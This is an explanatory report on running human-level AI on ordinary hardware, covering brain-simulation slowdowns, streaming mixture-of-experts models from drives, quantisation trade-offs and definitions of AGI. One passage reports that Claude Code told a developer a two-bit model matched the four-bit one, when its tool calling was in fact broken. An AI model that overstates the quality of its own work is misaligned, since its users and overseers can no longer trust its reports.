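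Running many copies at once would increase total output but wouldn't reduce the delay. While the drive spends 10,000 seconds reading 100 TB, an RTX 4090 could do the arithmetic for about 8,300 copies of the same mind, each working on its own problem. Every copy would use the same data as it was read, which is also how a graphics card reaches its rated speed. Together the copies would do about 80 per cent as much thinking as one person at normal speed. But they would all have to share one set of memories, and the working data for each would have to be small. This doesn't work if the program reads only the cells that are firing, since different copies would need different cells. Because each copy would take 27 years to do a day's thinking, the copies together still couldn't do a job that takes one mind a month of connected thought.

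The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines a society of emulated human minds, or ems, that run on computers at many different speeds. To work out how slow the slowest would be, Hanson asked AI Impacts for estimates of the brain's memory and computing power. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains his reasoning. An em that runs at half speed needs half as much computing hardware but just as much memory. Halving the speed therefore nearly halves the total cost while computing hardware is the main expense, but saves little once memory is. So the slowest ems should run at about the speed where memory and computing hardware cost the same.

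Using the prices of the time, Hanson estimated that this speed was between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle estimate, an em that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. A mind with a slowdown factor of 10,000 would run a million times faster than that em.

Hanson's estimate covers what a slow mind would cost, but little of what it could do. Grace remarks that living forever at such speeds would be a lot like dying. The estimate also leaves out the time spent moving data, which makes a mind run from disk slow. An em could avoid most of that delay by taking turns on a large, fast computer. It would load its 100 TB once, think at full speed for an hour, and then go back to storage for years. Its average speed would be very low, but its owner could wake it whenever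 there was work to do. A gaming PC can't do this because its memory can't hold the 100 TB, so it has to read from the drive again for every second of thought.

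## Checking the estimate against brain simulations

Simulating a brain-sized network of nerve cells is a practical test of these estimates. The machine has to pass signals through as many synapses as a brain contains, so its measured speed shows how far it falls short of its rated speed on this kind of work. Researchers have run such simulations since 2005, first on a small group of ordinary processors and most recently on an exascale supercomputer, which can do at least 10¹⁸ operations per second.

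### Izhikevich's run on 27 processors

Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist then at The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, finished his simulation on 27 October 2005. It had 100 billion neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses, the top of the usual range for a human brain. By his own account, copied in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, it represented a sheet of mammalian cortex 300 millimetres square and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. He ran it on a Beowulf cluster (standard computers linked by a network) with 27 processors running at 3 gigahertz. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days, about 4.3 million times slower than real time.

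TCU 360, a student news site that covered one of Izhikevich's lectures, reported that the computers had to process more than 10,000 TB of data, or about ten bytes per synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute gives a similar figure, 8,000 TB, for a network of this size, allowing four bytes for where each synapse leads and four for its changing state. Izhikevich's cluster could not store that much, so his program used a rule to generate each connection when needed.

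This avoided the storage problem but required extra arithmetic. In 50 days, 27 processors at 3 gigahertz go through about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles, or 350 for each synapse. Carlsmith's highest figure for synaptic signalling is 100 operations per synapse per second. At one operation per cycle, the cluster would have run 1.2 million times slower than real time, and it was only about 3.5 times slower than that.

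Storing the synapses would be practical today, since 41 of Micron's 245 TB drives could hold 10,000 TB. If every neuron fired once per second, and the computers could accept data as fast as the drives supplied it, the drives would deliver the data for one second of activity in about five hours instead of 50 days.

Regenerating the synapses also prevented the network from learning, because a rule can't reproduce connections that experience has changed. The institute described the run as a scaled-up version of an earlier model, with the same anatomy but without plasticity, the changes in synapses through which a brain learns (reproduced in Gruber 2013, *large brain simulations*). Sandberg and Bostrom called the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation" because it did not store its connections.

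### Larger machines and faster runs

In 2009 a team including IBM simulated a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* described the speed as near real time and predicted that simulating a human-sized cortex in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. Three years later IBM simulated 530 billion very simple neurons on Sequoia, then the world's second-fastest supercomputer. IBM's researchers, quoted in the Beowulf mailing list's *human-scale neural network simulation*, said that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete brain. The simulated neurons averaged only about 260 synapses each, far fewer than real neurons have.

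The 2013 run on Japan's K computer was smaller, but it could include learning. Live Science reported that it simulated 1.73 billion neurons and more than ten trillion synapses. It took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. The researchers called this 1 per cent of the brain's network, which is right if the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses. If the brain has 10¹⁴, the figure is about 10 per cent.

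The same machine later ran a model of the human cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but in the model they had relatively few synapses. In 2024 a group led from China published the Digital Brain, which has 86 billion neurons and runs on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). It took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, at average firing rates of 7 to 30 spikes per second.

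In 2025 another group simulated a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, K's successor. The simulation had nine million neurons and modelled each in far more detail, dividing it into parts with their own electrical behaviour. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulation's size and an estimated arithmetic speed of 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but not how long it took to simulate a second of brain activity.

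Feng and colleagues' own simulation, from September 2026, is the first in this series to combine 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses. It runs on 18,432 nodes (individual computers) of China's LineShine supercomputer. In 2013 Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers behind the K run, told Medical Xpress that exascale machines would be able to simulate the whole brain down to its individual nerve cells and synapses, and that he hoped to have such machines within a decade. The LineShine simulation has now reached that scale, at least in the number of neurons and synapses.

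A projected run on JUPITER, Europe's exascale machine in Germany, has attracted more attention. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that a team had demonstrated that a network with the cerebral cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on JUPITER. In the underlying paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a network of at most 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of an Italian supercomputer. To estimate what larger machines could hold, they had a few GPUs each build its share of a bigger network and measured the memory this took, without simulating any activity.

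| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Memory | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | Synapses not stored | 4.3 million |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Sequoia, 1.57 million cores | 1,500 TB | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | Over 10 trillion | 82,944 processors | About 1,000 TB | 2,400 |
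| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | Up to 1,400 TB | 578 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 224 TB | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Not given | Not given |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 V100 GPUs | One brain area per GPU | 15 |
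| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 10,600 TB installed | Brain time not stated |

CerebroSim's main phase took roughly 50 minutes. It ran about 3,000 times slower than real time if it covered one second of brain activity, or about 300 times slower if it covered ten seconds.

The fall in slowdown factors is an imperfect measure of progress. Most of the simulations Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed in 2008 ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. Sandberg and Bostrom attributed this mainly to research practice, because teams choose a network that fills their machine and then simulate as many seconds as they are willing to wait for. In 2007, one group had already simulated eight million simple neurons only 10 times slower than real time.

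The amount of detail in each simulated cell matters at least as much. In a 2006 simulation of 22 million neurons, each modeled as six parts, one second of simulated activity took 5,942 seconds to run on a machine rated at 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Scaling that up to 10¹⁴ synapses running in real time gives about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, close to the highest estimate based on counting operations.

### Why the machines fell short of their ratings

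Judging by operation counts alone, the simulations should have run much faster. The K computer could do about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's maximum of 100 operations per synapse per second, ten trillion synapses need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so K should have run its network 11 times faster than real time. It actually ran 2,400 times slower than real time, or about 27,000 times slower than predicted. The macaque simulation, which Golosio and colleagues ran on 32 of the V100 chips that Carlsmith used for comparison, was about 20,000 times slower than the same calculation predicts. The simulated cells may have fired more often than Carlsmith assumed, but even a tenfold difference would leave most of the gap unexplained.

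For simple cells, the main limits are memory and communication. A spike may require only an addition at each synapse, but the cells that receive it are scattered across the machine's memory, and many are on other nodes. Feng and colleagues found that memory access was the main limit on delivering spikes within a node. Between nodes, their messages averaged only 357 bytes, while network links usually need packets of several kilobytes to approach full speed. Sending the messages singly would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity, so the program bundles them and sends some early, during the simulated delay before the spikes reach their targets.

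Even with these improvements, CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of its nodes' combined rating of 2.2 × 10¹⁸. The 10¹⁷ operations at the top of Carlsmith's range would take these nodes a twentieth of a second at their full rating, but about four seconds at the speed they sustained.

The K simulation was also short of memory. According to Quartz, it used 24 bytes per synapse so that the synapses could learn. That comes to at least 240 TB. R&D World explains that each processor also stored one bit for every neuron in the whole network, to check whether an incoming spike concerned any of its own neurons. Adding processors therefore didn't reduce the memory each one needed for this check. At human scale, each processor would have needed 100 times as much memory as processors in the supercomputers of the time had.

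Golosio and colleagues had about 25 bytes of GPU memory available for each synapse in their largest run. If a human-level AI needed 24 bytes for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, its data would fill 2,400 TB instead of the 100 TB assumed in the disk calculation. Reading it all once from a single drive would take 240,000 seconds instead of 10,000. Much of this space holds details such as where a connection leads and how long its signals take to arrive, which a program that didn't copy individual cells might not need.

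Izhikevich's method of regenerating synapses instead of storing them can still save a great deal of memory. In a test on a small part of their model, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 65 per cent of the original by leaving out empty index entries, and to 22 per cent by also regenerating the synapses. Each time a neuron fires, they give a random-number generator the same starting number, so it produces the same connections. They report that this hardly affects the running time, presumably because the processors have a lot of spare computing capacity.

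Supercomputers split up the network largely because no single node can hold it, and they then have to send spikes between nodes. A program on one slow PC would avoid this traffic, but it would have to fit its data into memory or wait to read them from a drive. Arithmetic becomes a more serious limit when the simulated cells are detailed. For each neuron, the mouse simulation did nearly 3,000 times as many operations per second of machine time as CerebroSim.

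### Activity without ability

None of these networks can do the work of a person. Most use very simple cells, and nearly all of their wiring is statistical. CerebroSim divides the brain into about 20,000 blocks and uses brain scans to estimate how likely each block is to connect to each of the others. That gives at most 400 million probabilities for 100 trillion synapses, or one for every 250,000. The program draws synapse strengths at random. They never change, because Feng and colleagues think too little is known about plasticity to set its parameters across a whole brain.

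The result is like a neural network before training. It has a brain's storage capacity but almost none of its content, since a short set of rules and some scan data are enough to rebuild it. This is why regeneration saves so much memory.

The simulations mostly reproduce patterns of activity. Izhikevich's network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, two kinds of brain wave, and CerebroSim's cells fire more irregularly when its settings represent epilepsy. Scientific American remarked that the earlier large simulations looked much more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than like a cat's behaviour.

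Two of the runs came somewhat closer to showing ability. The cerebellum model reproduced the signals behind a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. After the Digital Brain's developers fitted it to brain scans, its activity correlated at 0.75 with the scans across the cortex. With further training, it could also predict fairly well how people would rate the emotional content of pictures. Both results are evidence that the models capture something about real brains, but a reflex and a fitted prediction are much simpler than an adult's intellectual work.

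Matching activity more exactly may not be the way to close the gap. In *Large scale model of the human brain* (2009), Izhikevich described a later model with only a million neurons but more realistic cells and synapses that learn. When he disturbed a single spike out of millions, the network's firing was completely different within half a second. If real brains are as sensitive, a person's abilities can't depend on the exact sequence of spikes, so a program could have the same abilities with quite different activity.

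The slow speed of brain simulations is weak evidence against the claim that existing hardware is enough to run human-level AI. Today's simulators use much of their computation to update cell voltages and track the delay on each connection. A program that reasons without imitating cells may not need to do either. A real-time simulation would not prove the claim either, unless the simulated brain could also think.

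The teams behind the later record runs had goals other than producing intelligence. According to Medical Design Briefs, the K team wanted to test the limits of its software and the computer. Feng and colleagues want to study brain disorders. The blogger who copied out Izhikevich's account in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* was instead interested in modelling the "smallest, simplest, and slowest brain that exhibits intelligence".

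## Checking the estimate against language models run on ordinary machines

Unlike the simulated brains, large language models already do some of a person's intellectual work. In 2026, hobbyists and researchers ran very large ones on laptops and gaming PCs that could hold only a fraction of the model in memory and kept the rest on a solid-state drive. The speeds of these models are a direct test of disk-backed memory. They are given below in tokens per second, where a token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, a little shorter than a word on average.

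### How a model runs from a drive

Nearly all of these runs use mixture-of-experts models. Most of the parameters (learned numbers) belong to separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these blocks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion, called its active parameters, for any one token. *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)* describes a successor with the same layout, in which 75 layers each have 256 experts and a token uses eight per layer.

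Colibri is a free program for running such models. Its author wrote and tested it on a 12-core laptop with 25 GB of RAM, according to the launch post, *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer*. The project's documentation, *colibrì*, explains how it works:

1. Colibri loads the parts of GLM-5.2 that every token uses, about 10 GB, into RAM and keeps them there. The experts stay on the drive, where they take up about 370 GB at four bits per parameter.
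2. At each layer, a small part of the network called the router scores the 256 experts for the current token and selects eight.
3. Colibri checks which of the eight are already in RAM and starts calculating with those.
4. Meanwhile it reads the missing ones from the drive, each in a single piece of about 19 MB.
5. It keeps these experts in a cache in spare RAM. When the cache is full, it discards the expert that has gone unused for longest. It also records which experts its owner's conversations use most and keeps those in RAM permanently.
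6. After the last layer, the model produces one token, and the cycle starts again for the next.

Each token needs 600 experts, or about 11 GB, which is 3 per cent of what is on the drive. Byrnes had this kind of program in mind when he argued that an AI could leave most of its knowledge in slower memory until it was needed. The 600 reads are 19 MB each, large enough for the drive to work at close to its full sequential speed, so the time depends almost entirely on the number of bytes. A brain simulation, by contrast, has to fetch billions of one-kilobyte records for each second of thought.

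Caching helps because neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts. In *Cacheable by Design?*, Suram (2026) recorded the router's choices in a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. An expert used for one token had a 44 per cent chance of being used for the next, twice the rate expected from random selection. In a simulation on computer code, a cache with room for 13 per cent of a layer's experts supplied 66 per cent of those requested. Even with perfect knowledge of future requests, it would have supplied only 79 per cent.

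*CECAR* (2026) quantifies this for the same model, which uses 384 experts per token. Fetching a missing expert takes 2.62 milliseconds on the test machine, so reading every expert from the drive would limit the model to 0.95 tokens per second. The model reached about 12 tokens per second with a cache and a router adjusted to favour experts already in the cache.

The 2026 projects built on work at Apple. In *LLM in a flash*, Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2023) ran a model with 6.7 billion parameters on a laptop, limiting it to enough memory for half of them. Although it was not a mixture-of-experts model, about 97 per cent of the artificial neurons in its largest blocks output zero for any given token, so the program could skip their parameters if it predicted which neurons those would be. The researchers added one technique at a time.

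| Technique | Data read per token | Reading speed | Reading time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole model | 13.4 GB | 6.1 GB/s | 2.2 s |
| Keep half of it in memory | 6.7 GB | 6.1 GB/s | 1.1 s |
| Predict the active neurons and read only those | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 0.74 s |
| Also keep the neurons that recent tokens used | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 0.16 s |
| Also store each neuron's input and output weights together | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 0.09 s |

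Predicting the active neurons cut the data by 87 per cent but the time by only a third, because the drive read small, scattered pieces much more slowly than large blocks. Storing related weights together recovered some of the lost speed. A mixture-of-experts model avoids most of the problem, since each expert is a large block and the router selects exactly the ones each token needs.

### The Colibri run, worked through

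The blog post Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* gives enough detail to check the arithmetic. The machine was a desktop with 128 GB of RAM and a mid-range drive that read experts at 2.99 GB per second. With an empty cache, the speed rule predicts

11 GB ÷ 3 GB per second ≈ 3.7 seconds per token.

The best measured speed was 0.42 tokens per second, or 2.4 seconds per token. This was faster than predicted because about 69 per cent of the experts requested were already in the cache, and because Colibri skipped experts to which the router had given little weight. Skipping reduced the number of experts requested per token from about 576 to 331. Without it, a token took 3.3 seconds.

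The prediction is close partly by luck, because it overestimates how much data is read from the drive and ignores the time spent on arithmetic. If 31 per cent of 331 experts were missing from the cache, the drive had to supply only about 2 GB per token, which takes 0.7 seconds. The program waited 0.95 seconds for the drive, or 40 per cent of the total. Multiplying by the experts' parameters took another 1.1 seconds, or 47 per cent, and everything else took 0.3 seconds. If reading and calculating had overlapped perfectly, a token would have taken about 1.4 seconds. A faster drive alone could not have doubled the speed on this machine.

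Each test generated only 24 tokens, so the cache had little time to learn which experts to keep. Sleeping Robots cites another user who got 1.10 tokens per second from the same processor with a faster drive and a longer warm-up, and Colibri's documentation lists 1.83 for that processor. The author's 25 GB laptop reached only 0.05 to 0.1. *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf* reports about 0.4 tokens per second from a different program on a PC with 30 GB of RAM and a mid-range graphics card, so the result does not depend on one developer's code.

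A model generating 0.42 tokens per second needs 6.6 hours for a task that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and writing. If a person thinks in words at roughly the pace of speech, say three tokens per second, the model is about 7 times slower. That assumes the model needs no more tokens than the person would.

### Faster machines and larger models

In March 2026, the developer Dan Woods got a much higher speed from a laptop. Willison (2026) describes in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* how Woods gave the Apple paper to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code ran 90 experiments and wrote a program that runs a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of RAM.

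The first version stored the experts at two bits per parameter and produced at least 5.5 tokens per second. Woods then found that the model could no longer call tools, or write commands for other programs to carry out. He changed to four bits, which restored tool calling but increased the files from 120 to 209 GB and lowered the speed to 4.36 tokens per second. *Flashchat*, a later copy of his project, lists the same speed.

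Woods had also cut the number of experts per token from ten to four. At four bits, four experts per layer come to about 1.6 GB per token. According to a post in the Nvidia forum thread *SSD Expert Streaming*, the laptop's drive reads 17.5 GB per second, so reading 1.6 GB would take 0.09 seconds. Each token took 0.23 seconds, about two and a half times as long. The drive's speed still explains much of the result, since another user in the thread measured only 3.5 and 6.6 GB per second on two small desktop machines sold for AI work.

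By November, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had doubled Woods's speed without cutting the number of experts. In *PagedMoE*, they ran the same Qwen model on a gaming PC with 64 GB of RAM and an RTX 5090 graphics card. At four bits per parameter, it produced 5.71 tokens per second. In a similar four-bit setup, a 24 GB cache supplied 57 per cent of the data, but the PC still read about 1.6 GB per token and spent 49 per cent of its time waiting for the drive.

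To reduce the reading, Lin and colleagues gave important experts more bits than unimportant ones. Once the router has scored the experts, and before any reading starts, the program decides how many bits each one gets. Most formats would need a separate file for each level of precision, so a two-bit copy in the cache would be useless when the next token needed four bits. They instead stored the first bit of every parameter in an expert together, then every second bit, and so on. A two-bit expert is therefore the first half of a four-bit one, and the program fetches only the missing half. At an average of 2.5 bits, the speed rose to 8.89 tokens per second. GLM-5.2 reached 2.64 on the same PC, six times its speed in the Sleeping Robots test.

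Some people have reported running models with a trillion or more parameters on laptops. Willison (2026) relayed social media posts about Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, including one that put its speed at about 1.7 tokens per second on a laptop with 128 GB of RAM. Runs of its successor, the 2.78-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, are better documented. SQLite Cloud's *WARP* (2026) reports running it on a 64 GB MacBook Pro at 0.45 to 0.62 tokens per second.

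The developers' numbers are consistent with the speed rule. With an empty cache, a token needs about 17 GB of experts, and the laptop's drive sustains 12.78 GB per second, so reading them should take about 1.3 seconds. The measured time is 1.6 to 2.2 seconds per token. When the developers moved the model to an external drive that reads 0.94 GB per second, a token took 13 seconds. They also checked every layer's output against a standard implementation. Colibri also runs Kimi K3, at about 9.4 seconds per token, so that model's size doesn't prevent it from running on a personal computer.

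### Keeping the model in RAM

A machine with enough RAM to hold the whole model doesn't have to wait for a drive. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU–GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, OSDI 2026) describes a server with two processors, 1.15 TB of RAM and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. The server runs DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, at its original eight-bit precision and produces 21.5 tokens per second. The processors handle the experts, and the graphics cards handle the parts that every token uses.

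Memory bandwidth is the limit here too. The experts for one token contain about 20 billion parameters, or 20 GB. The processors read such data at 947 GB per second in tests, so reading the experts would take 22 milliseconds. A token takes 47 milliseconds in all, and Wang and colleagues attribute about 60 per cent of that, or 28 milliseconds, to the processors' work on the experts.

| Model | Machine | Experts kept on | Bits per expert parameter | Tokens per second | Time for 10,000 tokens |
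|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 397 billion | 48 GB laptop (Woods) | Drive | 4 | 4.36 | 38 minutes |
| Qwen, 397 billion | 64 GB gaming PC (Lin and colleagues) | Drive | 2.5 on average | 8.89 | 19 minutes |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion | 25 GB laptop (Colibri's author) | Drive | 4 | 0.05–0.1 | 28–56 hours |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion | 128 GB desktop (Sleeping Robots) | Drive | 4 | 0.42 | 6.6 hours |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion | 64 GB gaming PC (Lin and colleagues) | Drive | 2.5 on average | 2.64 | 1 hour |
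| Kimi K3, 2.78 trillion | 64 GB laptop (SQLite Cloud) | Drive | 3 | 0.45–0.62 | 4.5–6.2 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 1.15 TB server (Wang and colleagues) | RAM | 8 | 21.5 | 8 minutes |

The server is about 50 times as fast as the Sleeping Robots desktop on a model of similar size, even though it moves twice as many bits per parameter. Although it isn't a typical home computer, it has no data-centre AI chips.

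### Where running from a drive fails

Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, are the worst case. A dense model the size of GLM-5.2 would fill about 372 GB at four bits per parameter. A 3 GB/s drive would need two minutes to read all of it for each token, so 10,000 tokens would take two weeks. Alizadeh and colleagues avoided reading the whole model for each token only because most of their model's neurons output zero. To get that effect in other models, they used versions that researchers had altered and retrained.

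The model also has to process the user's prompt before it starts to answer, which can be slow. Suram ran a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters on a PC with 32 GB of RAM, and it processed prompts at 0.25 tokens per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token prompt, about two pages, would take 67 minutes. Kimi K3 would take about 12 minutes to process one picture of 896 by 896 pixels, because the picture occupies 256 positions in the prompt and each takes about 2.8 seconds.

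A better program can avoid most of this delay. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the program can read each expert once and use it for every token that needs it. Even in groups of 16 tokens, this cut Kimi K3's reads by a factor of 2.35. With thousands of tokens, the program would read nearly every expert once, which for GLM-5.2 takes about two minutes on a 3 GB/s drive, however long the prompt is. According to Colibri's documentation, a PC with an RTX 5080 card processed a 3,324-token prompt in 90 seconds with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues use a similar method to send experts from RAM to the graphics cards, and their server processes 32,000 tokens in under 30 seconds.

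Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, can slow them down when they run from a drive. A predictor that needs little computation drafts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. This saves time when the model is in fast memory, because one pass can produce several tokens. But the drafted tokens need different experts, and the program has to read those even for drafts that the model rejects. In the Sleeping Robots test, the model accepted 52 per cent of the drafts, yet the number of experts requested rose from about 331 to 914 per token and speed fell from 0.42 to 0.29 tokens per second. Part of that fall may have occurred because Colibri's setting to skip low-weight experts didn't work with drafting on, since the results were then almost the same with or without it. In the tests without skipping, drafting reduced the speed only from 0.30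 to 0.28.

Running many conversations at once should increase total output, since they can share each expert the program reads. When Suram tried this on the 235-billion-parameter model, eight conversations together produced 0.189 tokens per second, up from 0.128 for one. Thirty-two should have reached 0.35 but produced only 0.087, because the operating system kept discarding data that another conversation was about to need. Suram thinks a program designed to read through the whole model in order could fix this, but nobody in these tests had built one, so the idea that thousands of copies could share one drive's output is still only a calculation.

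Too large a cache slows the model down even more. When SQLite Cloud's developers raised Kimi K3's cache from 17 to 23 GB, the program found more experts in it, but speed fell from 0.63 to less than 0.1 tokens per second. The laptop had run out of RAM, so the operating system was moving parts of the cache back to the drive.

### What compression and skipping cost

Most of these models differ slightly from the versions their developers released. Wang and colleagues kept the original precision, and the model on their server scored within about 1.2 points of the official results on two general-knowledge tests. The others reduced the precision (quantisation) to save memory and time, and some also skipped experts.

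Storing each parameter in four bits usually does little harm if the conversion is good. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, calls its four-bit version of GLM-5.2 generally lossless. But according to Colibri's documentation, older four-bit files of GLM-5.2 use one scaling factor for a whole row of parameters instead of one for each small group, and they score about 9 points lower on quality and can make the model repeat itself. The 384 GB file in the Sleeping Robots test appears to be one of these older files.

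Below four bits the evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues' results for their 2.5-bit average look very good.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, 2.5 bits | GLM-5.2, original | GLM-5.2, 2.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 97.5% | 96.9% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 54.6% | 52.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% |

Some of these differences are probably noise, since Lin and colleagues' four-bit GLM-5.2 scored higher than the original on both tests. Unsloth measured how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token matches the original's, which is a more sensitive test. Its two-bit version of GLM-5.2 matches about 82 per cent of the time and its one-bit version 76 per cent. Many of the mismatches are presumably harmless, such as one synonym replacing another, but a single wrong character can make a command to another program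 fail.

This may be what happened to Woods's two-bit version. Claude had reported that this version's output was indistinguishable from the four-bit version's, but Willison thought the evaluations were thinly described, and the broken tool calls were discovered only later. Two bits are sometimes enough. The developer of *DwarfStar*, another program that can run models from a drive, says its two-bit files call tools reliably and work well in coding agents. These files are for different models, mainly DeepSeek V4 Flash. Like Woods's version, they compress only the experts and leave the rest of the model at its original precision, so that alone doesn't explain the difference.

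Skipping experts has a similar limit. Kimi K3 normally uses 16 experts per layer. With eight, it ran about 50 per cent faster and gave the same continuations on the prompts that SQLite Cloud's developers tried. With four, its next-token predictions still looked close to those it made with 16, but its output stopped following the prompt within a few tokens.

Suram tried to avoid the loss by training small models from scratch to reuse the same experts from one token to the next. This cut the number of experts missing from the cache by up to 60 per cent, but made the models 2 to 3 per cent worse on perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Settings that kept the loss under 1 per cent reduced the missing experts by only 15 per cent. These models had just 137 million parameters, and a partial test at 340 million showed no sign that the loss shrinks with size.

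## Judging whether the models that fit are human-level

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 already run on personal computers, so existing hardware can run human-level AI by any standard that such models meet. Proposed standards range from holding a conversation to inventing new science. The best AI systems of late 2026 clearly meet the first, but people disagree about whether they meet the rest.

### Four standards

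Turing's test is the easiest test of human-level AI to pass. In March 2025, participants in one such test judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans, according to a passage from *Nature* in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Turing had predicted only that a machine would fool an average interrogator about 30 per cent of the time. In *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, Cogliati's argument about ordinary PCs relies on a looser version, in which the computer only has to convince someone that it is at least as smart as a person. He suggests trying this at home with a one-billion-parameter model, but an impression formed that way is much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

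*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard closer to what most people mean by human-level. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the researchers adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. They chose ten broad abilities from a theory of intelligence based on more than a century of such test results, and made each worth ten points, so a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

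| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total doesn't show how uneven the scores are. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90 per cent on speed and zero on storing memories still gains nine points, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the simple average, because it lets strength in one area make up for having no ability in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) approves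 of the fixed list of abilities, because a developer can't pass by choosing a favourable subset. But it notes that the definition doesn't settle whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies. This matters because many jobs depend on noticing that something needs doing.

A slow machine could never score 100, however able it was, because the points for speed depend on reading rate and reaction time, and some of the points for hearing and speech depend on conversing without long delays. Anyone who applies this definition to an AI running from a disk has to leave those parts out.

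Outperforming professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation is a much harder standard. An AI that falls short in a single occupation fails it, so AI could match a capable adult at most desk work long before meeting the standard. No person could meet it, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid measuring AI against everyone's combined skills.

Byrnes's standard, doing science as well as von Neumann, requires exceptional inventiveness. In early 2023 he wrote in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that he was quite confident that meeting this standard would take important new ideas in AI. He thought an AI could plausibly pass the easier test in the Metaculus forecast and still be a paradigm shift away from one that could directly threaten humanity's existence.

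### The case that AI is already human-level

The best-known argument that AI has already reached human level is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026 by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. It concludes that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

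They reject the idea of a single decisive test, because people don't judge each other's intelligence that way either. According to Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, they instead sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- At the expert tier, a system has to win gold medals at olympiads, solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters.
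- The superhuman tier demands revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that leading language models already meet the first two. They don't require the third, since few people meet it and nobody concludes that the rest lack general intelligence. On this view, Byrnes's bar is above human level.

A Conffab writer who has worked with technology for over 40 years thought of language models as power tools until December 2025. He says the agents released since then act autonomously, take responsibility and interact as a capable, educated person would. This is one user's impression, but it concerns real work, which exams measure poorly.

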